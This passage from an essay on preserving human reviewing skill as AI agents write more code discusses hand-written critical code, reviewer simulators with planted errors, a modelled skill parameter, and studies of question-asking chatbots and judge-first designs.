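The most obvious remedy is for people to keep making some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control was impractical. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand even when they know Claude could do it. One rule in the Carnegie Mellon sample requires that people write any code that affects security, authentication or core data structures, and that a lead engineer review it.

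Writing the riskiest parts by hand gives people practice where a missed fault would do the most harm. But it could make the product worse if an agent would have written those parts with fewer faults, and it may not provide enough practice, depending on how much reviewing teaches. In the first version of the model, keeping skill at 0.6 requires a person to spend just over half of their time making things if ρ is 0.3, about a sixth if it is 0.6, and none if it is 0.67 or more. None of the sources for these practices includes a test of whether the practices keep people good at reviewing.

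A simulator for reviewers could consist of old code changes with planted errors. Bainbridge's caution that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault applies here too, so training should teach general strategies for finding faults as well as the particular faults in the exercises.

Another approach is to make reviewing better practice, for instance by giving each reviewer fewer changes and telling them later which faults they missed. In the model, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 for someone who spends 10% of their time making things improves their skill from 0.33 to 0.58. With ρ at 0.3, they would have to spend nearly half their time making things to get the same improvement. If careful review does raise ρ that much, it may preserve skill more efficiently than a return to writing code by hand.

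AI tools could also ask questions instead of giving answers. In the MIT study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). The researchers did not randomly assign people to these chatbot styles, and the chatbot adapted to what people said, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have led it to ask more questions. The researchers also looked at many conversational strategies, and some would probably have correlated with accuracy by chance.

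Randomised experiments on tools that hold back answers have had mixed results. The hint-giving mathematics tutor in Turkey largely avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot caused. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, describes one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on a later exam without AI by 0.34 standard deviations. Restricted access raised them by 0.13, a gain that could be due to chance.

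Trattner reports a test of a related idea, making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The study randomly assigned 552 American adults to check ten health claims in one of three ways. Some saw the AI's answer first, some had to look at evidence and judge the claim first, and some practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them returned and judged sixteen new claims with evidence but no AI answer. People who had judged first did not do detectably better than people who had seen the answer first, but the study was too imprecise to show that the two methods were equally good. Judging first may still help reviewers catch errors in the work in front of them, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes them better at reviewing later.
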